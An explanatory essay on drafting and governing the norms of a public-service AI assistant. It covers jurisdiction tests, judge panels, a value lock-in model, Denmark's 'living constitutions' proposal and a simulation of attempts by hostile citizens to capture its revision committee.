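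She can test for jurisdictional defaults with pairs of prompts that differ only in the country. *Place Matters* (2025) used a template with slots for the legal question and the place, which was Los Angeles, London or Sydney. She could ask "My disability benefit has been refused. How long do I have to challenge it?" about Britain, New Zealand and the United States, and once without naming a country. The deadline should change with the country, but the assistant should be equally willing to explain the process each time. If the question names no country, the assistant should answer for the country the office is in, and say so.

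She could adapt the scoring rule in *WildSEEK* (2026). Under that rule, an answer fails if it treats American law or agencies as the norm when nothing in the question points to the United States, unless it clearly warns the user. Mentioning Universal Credit, a British benefit, or a currency other than the dollar counts as a sign that the user is not American. The currency sign doesn't help Australians or New Zealanders, who also use dollars.

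The judges of the letters should include refused claimants, benefits officials, charity advisers, and randomly chosen members of the public. She should report each group's verdict separately. The margin of error on an even split is about 20 percentage points with 25 judges in a group and about 10 with 100, so close cases need the larger group.

When the judges disagree with the assistant or with one another, she has to work out whether someone made a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a way to do this. Four people labelled whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. They then judged all the explanations, including their own. The researchers counted a label as an error only if nobody who had chosen it still stood by their explanation.

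The drafter can likewise ask her judges for reasons, show them everyone's reasons and any facts they lacked, and ask them to decide again. She could then apply this rule:

| After the second round | Diagnosis | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Most judges in every group reject the letter | Model error | Has the developer retrain the assistant, or rewrites the norm if it allowed the letter |
| Groups disagree about a fact, such as whether claimants read small print | Missing evidence | Finds out |
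| Groups still disagree about what matters more | Public disagreement | Leaves the model alone and refers the norm for review |
| Judges agree, but the assistant's letters vary from run to run | Model error | Adds cases and trains again |

Suppose 80 per cent of officials accept a letter that mentions once that most appeals fail, while 70 per cent of claimants who were refused reject it. If the two groups still disagree after reading each other's reasons, training the assistant to agree with the officials would make its answers more consistent but leave the public as divided as before.

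### When the norms themselves change

An assistant that passes these tests will eventually go out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied the problem at Google DeepMind with a mathematical model in which everybody has a personal AI assistant. Each person has values V, and the assistant keeps a record M of them. E stands for the values that would best suit present conditions. For one person and one assistant, the equations are

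rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its record, w is how fast the person learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates the record. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the person's values end up behind them by

lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be v/w. At the default settings (α and λ both 0.1, w 0.05), the assistant doubles it from 20v to 40v. Raising only α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120v, while raising only λ to 0.5 reduces it to 24v. An assistant therefore does the most harm when it influences people strongly and updates its record slowly. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in. In their simulations, people with more influential assistants also took longer to recover from a sudden change in conditions.

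If AI assistants slow changes in the public's values, and officials take their norms from the public, official norms will change more slowly too. Under an uncodified constitution, a convention could then persist after people have stopped seeing a reason for it.

A written specification has a different effect because it pulls everyone towards the same point. Suppose that the values best suited to two groups are +1 and −1, that the groups never meet, and that a specification at 0 pulls on each assistant's record as hard as the assistant's user does. At the default settings, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. A text meant to express a country's shared values could therefore halve the differences between its groups without anyone changing their mind for a reason.

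Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants should pull less and update faster when people have fallen behind. But their equations treat E as the right direction to move in, and the researchers acknowledge that the model can't distinguish a good change from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights. If a government spent years persuading people that appeals are selfish, an assistant that adapted quickly would soon help to discourage appeals. The model also contains no data about real people, so its figures show how the assumptions interact, not how large the effect will be. It can support revising an assistant's norms regularly, but someone still has to decide which changes to accept.

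### The Danish proposal

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes, using Denmark as an example, that the public and a committee keep revising the text that a national model learns from. The first draft could draw on existing sources, including Danish and European law, the ethics of professions such as medicine and social work, and a 2016 survey in which Danes put the welfare society, freedom and trust among their top values. Every statement would be labelled with its source and author.

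Each provision would also carry one of three marks:

- **Settled** means that discussion has produced a wording to which nobody has a serious objection. Most provisions should be settled, and commitments based on human rights are settled from the start.
- **Contested** means that people still disagree in good faith after discussion, and that their views follow their social position. The text then gives a main wording and one or more minority wordings, all with the same standing, and records who proposed each and why.
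- **Underdetermined** means that the text deliberately leaves the question open until someone uses the model in a particular setting. The main example is a model that works under several countries' laws.

Anyone taking part can propose marking a provision as contested, but only the committee can approve the proposal. The proposer has to show that the disagreement has persisted after informed discussion, that it involves a group and not just individuals, and that it concerns values, since evidence could settle a dispute about facts. The committee reviews contested provisions at fixed intervals. It can mark one as settled again if the disagreement has faded, or make a minority wording the main one. The same committee drafts every wording, because a separate body might write the minority's version badly.

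The proposal doesn't specify what the model should do with a contested provision. The model might describe the range of reasonable views, follow the main wording unless a service has chosen another, or pass the question to a person. Beltoft and colleagues compare minority wordings to dissenting judgments, which later judges sometimes adopt. A British text could, for example, preserve as a minority wording Lord Kerr's view in *Elgizouli* that the common law forbids helping another country to execute someone.

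In the invented benefits office, the requirement to give the deadline and the steps for appealing would probably be marked settled. If the test judges split as in the example above, whether a letter may mention that most appeals fail would be marked contested. Which country's procedure applies to a claimant who has moved abroad could be marked underdetermined. Whether the notice stops people with good cases from appealing would get no mark, because the office can investigate it.

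The marks suit a society without an agreed text, because the drafter no longer has to pretend that people agree. But requiring a disagreement to belong to a group favours organised people, so claimants who have been refused may find it hard to show that they are a constituency. Marking human rights as settled from the start also assumes agreement on what they are, which Northern Ireland's parties had not reached after more than twenty years.

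### What the simulation assumed

Beltoft and colleagues simulated such a process to test whether hostile people could take it over. Their model has 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers hold 25 of the seats, and citizens chosen by lottery hold the rest. In each of 100 rounds, citizens propose 20 provisions, each either harmful or harmless, and some citizens claim that existing provisions should be contested. The committee can handle 20 items a round.

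Hostile citizens either proposed harmful provisions (a capture attack) or flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement (a dilution attack). In a mixed attack, half of them did each. A run passed if at least 90 per cent of the adopted provisions were harmless. The researchers ran each setting 30 times and looked for the largest share of hostile citizens at which at least 95 per cent of runs passed.

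| Attack | Largest tolerable share of hostile citizens |
|---|---|
| Capture | 55% |
| Mixed | 65% |
| Dilution | 80% |

The text survived even when most citizens wanted to wreck it, because the developers held half the seats and the researchers assumed that every developer was honest.

The voting rules show how much depends on this. An honest member votes for a harmful proposal by mistake 15 per cent of the time, and a hostile member votes for it 95 per cent of the time. If *h* of the 50 members are hostile, a harmful proposal can expect

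0.15(50 − *h*) + 0.95*h* = 7.5 + 0.8*h*

votes. It needs 25, so it is more likely than not to pass once 22 members are hostile. The middle column below shows how many citizens would have to be hostile for a typical lottery to produce 22 such members. The last column gives the simulation's results under a mixed attack when at least three-quarters of citizens were hostile.

| Developers' share of seats | Hostile citizens needed for 22 hostile members | Share of adopted provisions that were harmless (median) |
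|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 0% |
| 25% | 59% | 0% |
| 50% | 88% | 58% |
| 75% | Impossible | 100% |
| 100% | Impossible | 100% |

The capture attack succeeds with well under 88 per cent of citizens hostile, partly because the number of hostile members picked varies from one lottery to the next. When most proposals are harmful, a run can also fail even if the committee approves only a few of them.

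The researchers did not simulate hostile developers, but the same formula can be used to estimate their effect. If all 25 developers were hostile and every citizen were honest, a harmful proposal would receive 27.5 votes on average and a harmless one 22.5. The committee would adopt most of the harmful proposals and reject most of the harmless ones. The simulation therefore supports only the conclusion that the process resists hostile citizens when the developers are honest.

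Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge much of this, including that giving developers three-quarters of the seats would reduce citizens' real power, and that public input of this kind is mostly consultation, which no one has a duty to act on. They also found that the committee fell behind even when everyone was honest. On average, 465 items were still waiting at the end, and only 77 per cent of the harmless proposals had got into the text.

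Two simplifications matter more for a country arguing about its values. In the simulation, each provision is objectively harmful or harmless, but in a real dispute each side may think the other's proposal is harmful. A majority that disliked a minority's views could easily call its members hostile. The simulated citizens also don't belong to groups, so the simulation can't show whether the contested mark serves its main purpose of protecting a minority.

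The arithmetic suggests a better committee. About 29 of the 50 members must be honest, but they need not be developers. A country could give the reserved seats to people who answer to different institutions, such as an ombudsman's staff, retired judges and advice charities, so that no single employer could control the vote. In the invented example, the benefits office and the company that supplies its assistant should not hold half the seats. If they did, they could vote down most of the minority wordings that claimants proposed, however many there were.
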